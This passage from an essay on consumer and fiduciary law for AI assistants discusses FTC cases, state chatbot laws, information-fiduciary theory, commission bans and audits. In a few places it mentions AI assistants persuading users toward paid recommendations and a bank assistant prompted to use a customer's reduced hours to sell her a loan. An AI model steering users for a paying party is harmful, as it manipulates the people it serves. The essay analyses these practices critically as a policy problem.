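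Some of the FTC's cases closely resemble the paid recommendations in Carol's app. LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, told visitors that its rankings were objective, but according to the FTC, it sold the positions to lenders. LendEDU settled in 2020 for $350,000. Credit Karma, an app that shows people their credit scores and recommends credit cards, told users that they were "pre-approved" for certain cards. The FTC said that for many of these offers, almost a third of applicants were turned down. Credit Karma knew from its own tests that "pre-approved" drew more clicks than a more accurate phrase. It agreed to pay $3 million.

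In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, to settle FTC accusations that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without proper consent and made it hard to cancel.

LendEDU and Credit Karma both made claims to users that the FTC could show were false or misleading. The persuading assistants in the book experiment rarely made such claims, and the FTC would struggle to prove that a lukewarm description of a rival book is deceptive. An undisclosed payment is easier to pursue, because leaving out an important fact can also deceive people.

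American states have recently passed stricter laws for children. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) describes a law signed in October that lists a dozen features companion chatbots may not use with anyone under 18. It takes effect on 1 January. California's law on chatbots and children was signed on 10 September. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that companies must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone. Some adults may therefore get protections meant for children.

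States still rely mostly on general consumer law to protect adults. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults.

### Companies with the duties of a doctor

A doctor has a duty to act in his patient's interest. If he prescribes a drug because its maker pays him, she can complain that he broke that duty without having to prove that he manipulated her. The law calls someone with such a duty a fiduciary. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed extending the idea to companies that hold personal data. His *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015) defines an information fiduciary as someone who takes on special duties because of their relationship with another person.

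In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy*, Balkin (2020) lists three duties that companies would owe their users. Confidentiality would restrict what a company passes on, such as the chat titles that several AI services sent to outside trackers. Care would require it not to harm users through negligence. Loyalty would forbid it to use their data against them. The duties would also "run with the data", so anyone who received a user's records would owe that user the same duties.

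Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed the third duty in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022). They ask whether loyalty should mean obedience or a promise to act in people's best interests. In the month when Carol's boiler breaks, an obedient app would keep urging her to save 200 pounds because she asked it to, while an app acting in her best interests would suggest a pause. But if the app could overrule Carol for her own good, the company could use that as an excuse to overrule her for its own benefit. Richards and Hartzog avoid some of this danger by stating the duty largely as a prohibition. A company may not process data or design its products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust it.

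The best-known objections come from Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. Lina Khan later chaired the FTC. Khan and Pozen's *Symposium* post sets out the main points, using Facebook as the example:

- Facebook's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders.
- Only advertisers pay Facebook, so it will have little economic reason to put users first unless it gives up advertising based on their behaviour. Balkin had ruled out requiring that.
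- A doctor needs sensitive information to treat a patient and uses expert judgement on her behalf. Facebook runs a communications network, which could work without tracking people across the internet.
- Clients normally understand and approve the basic terms of a fiduciary relationship, but surveys suggest that more than two-thirds of Facebook's users don't know that it classifies their interests and traits.

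Balkin replied in 2020 that these duties are fully compatible with those that managers owe shareholders. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Tuch, 2021) explains that they are compatible because corporate law requires a company to meet its legal obligations to users, just as it must obey safety laws that reduce its profits. This seems right, and it answers the first objection.

The objection about advertising is harder to answer. Balkin says that the duties would transform existing business models, because companies would have legal incentives to act in users' interests. Tuch adds that fiduciary law has worked despite strong self-interest in other fields, such as asset management, but accepts that the scope and strictness of the duties need to be specified.

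The broker Charles Schwab is a good test of both arguments. It ran an automated investment service that charged no advisory fee, and as an investment adviser it owed its clients a fiduciary duty. The service kept part of each client's money in cash, on which Schwab's own bank earned interest. According to the SEC, the American financial regulator, Schwab's analysis showed that this would leave clients worse off under most market conditions, but Schwab told them it had chosen the amount by a disciplined investment method. In 2022 it agreed to pay $187 million, without admitting or denying the charges. A company with shareholders can evidently also owe a duty to its clients, and a regulator can enforce it. But the duty didn't remove the temptation to profit at clients' expense, and the regulator took years to act.

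The SEC mainly faulted Schwab for what it had told its clients. American investment advisers can often satisfy their duty of loyalty by fully disclosing a conflict of interest and getting the client's informed consent. If companies could do the same with personal data, Carol's app could disclose the commission, she would tap "I agree", and the duty would protect her no better than consent alone. A stricter duty would forbid the company to rank accounts by commission even if she had agreed to it. Whether consent is enough to satisfy the duty probably matters more than whether lawyers call the company a fiduciary.

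The contrast Khan and Pozen drew between Facebook and doctors in 2019 is also weaker for AI assistants. Facebook connected people and showed them posts, but an AI assistant advises Carol on her debts. To get useful advice, she has to give it sensitive details, just as she would a human adviser. The case for treating it as a fiduciary is therefore stronger than it was for a social network, at least when it gives personal advice.

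Daniel Solove, who had proposed something similar before Balkin, replies on the TeachPrivacy blog that Khan and Pozen took the idea far too literally. He hadn't meant courts to apply existing fiduciary law directly to technology companies. Serwin, Richards and colleagues, in *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty*, argue that a related duty already exists in Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated. If a business depends on personal data, its directors must make sure it uses the data lawfully and sustainably. They owe this duty to the company, so it doesn't give Carol a claim of her own.

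More than a dozen Democratic senators introduced a federal bill based on Balkin's idea in December 2018, but Congress didn't pass it. Public Citizen's tracker of state bills, *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, lists a North Carolina bill with a duty of loyalty as introduced in 2025.

Britain has gone further for financial companies. Since July 2023, its Consumer Duty has required them to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and support customers in pursuing their financial objectives. The regulator says this doesn't make them fiduciaries. But under these rules, Carol's bank would struggle to justify why its assistant used information about her reduced hours to sell her a loan.

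### A right not to be manipulated

In *Manipulation* (2025), Cass Sunstein proposes a more general protection, a right not to be manipulated by anyone. He argues that people have a moral right of this kind because manipulation treats them as less than capable of choosing for themselves. He adds that it tends to make their lives worse, since the manipulator usually knows less than they do about what would be good for them.

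The second reason may apply less strongly to a company with a detailed profile. A company whose app has three years of Carol's bank statements may know better than she does how she will feel about a concert ticket in March. But knowing what is good for her doesn't give the company a reason to act on it if a lender pays more.

Turning the moral right into a legal one is difficult because a law against every kind of manipulation would cover flirting and most political speeches, and companies couldn't tell in advance what it forbade. In an earlier article, Sunstein therefore suggested starting with particular practices and concentrating on manipulation that resembles theft, where a company takes people's money without their real agreement. The proposed European blacklist works similarly. This approach would cover a trial that quietly turns into a paid subscription, and perhaps the airline's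 voucher. It wouldn't easily cover the paid recommendation that suits Carol, because she hasn't lost any money.

### Removing the reason to mislead

Rules about influence and loyalty depend on someone catching the companies that break them. Governments can also remove the incentive to break them. British regulators did this for investment advice at the end of 2012 by banning the companies that make investment products from paying commission to advisers. Customers now pay for advice themselves, often through a charge on their investments. Europe Economics, a consultancy that reviewed the reform for the regulator in 2014, found that sales had moved away from products that used to pay high commissions.

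The disadvantage is that many people won't pay for advice. Fewer than one British adult in ten gets regulated financial advice in a given year, although the ban on commission isn't the only reason. An AI assistant could reduce this problem because it costs little to run. The British ban covers investments, but a website that recommends ordinary savings accounts can still take commission from banks.

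A less drastic remedy separates advisers from sellers inside one company. In 2003 ten large investment banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion after American regulators accused them of letting analysts praise companies' shares to win those companies' business. The banks had to separate analysts from bankers and stop basing analysts' pay on deals. OpenAI's promise to keep advertising out of ChatGPT's answers is similar, but voluntary.

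Since 1940, American law has restricted paying investment advisers by results. An adviser generally can't take a share of a client's gains unless the client is wealthy. Such a fee would seem the best way to align their interests, but an adviser who shares the gains and not the losses has a reason to gamble with the client's money. A budgeting app that took a share of Carol's savings would have a milder version of the same problem.

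Other designers would keep the profile on the user's own device. Google tried a version of this in its Chrome browser, which sorted a person's recent browsing into topics, such as fitness or travel, on her own computer and gave advertisers only a few of them. Google announced in October 2025 that it would retire the system. Even with wider adoption by advertisers, it would have changed only where the profile was kept, because its purpose was still to choose advertisements. Carol's app could download a list of every savings account and rank them on her phone. The banks would learn nothing about her, but she would still get bad advice if the company had written the ranking formula to favour accounts that paid it high commissions.

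An outside auditor could check that formula. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to have an independent audit every year, and the first reports came out in late 2024. The platforms choose and pay their auditors, who check whether the platforms comply with the Act, not whether users reached their goals. According to Levy, California now requires independent audits of whether chatbot developers comply with its new child-safety rules. Balkin would go further and let government regulators inspect companies' algorithms directly, as part of a bargain in which online companies accept public duties in return for their broad legal immunity for what users post.

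An auditor with access to the bank's system prompt could read the sentence about loans. If the software had instead learned by itself that worried customers accept more loans, the prompt would contain no such sentence, and the auditor would have to compare the recommendations the assistant gives customers in different circumstances, much as the outside researcher would.
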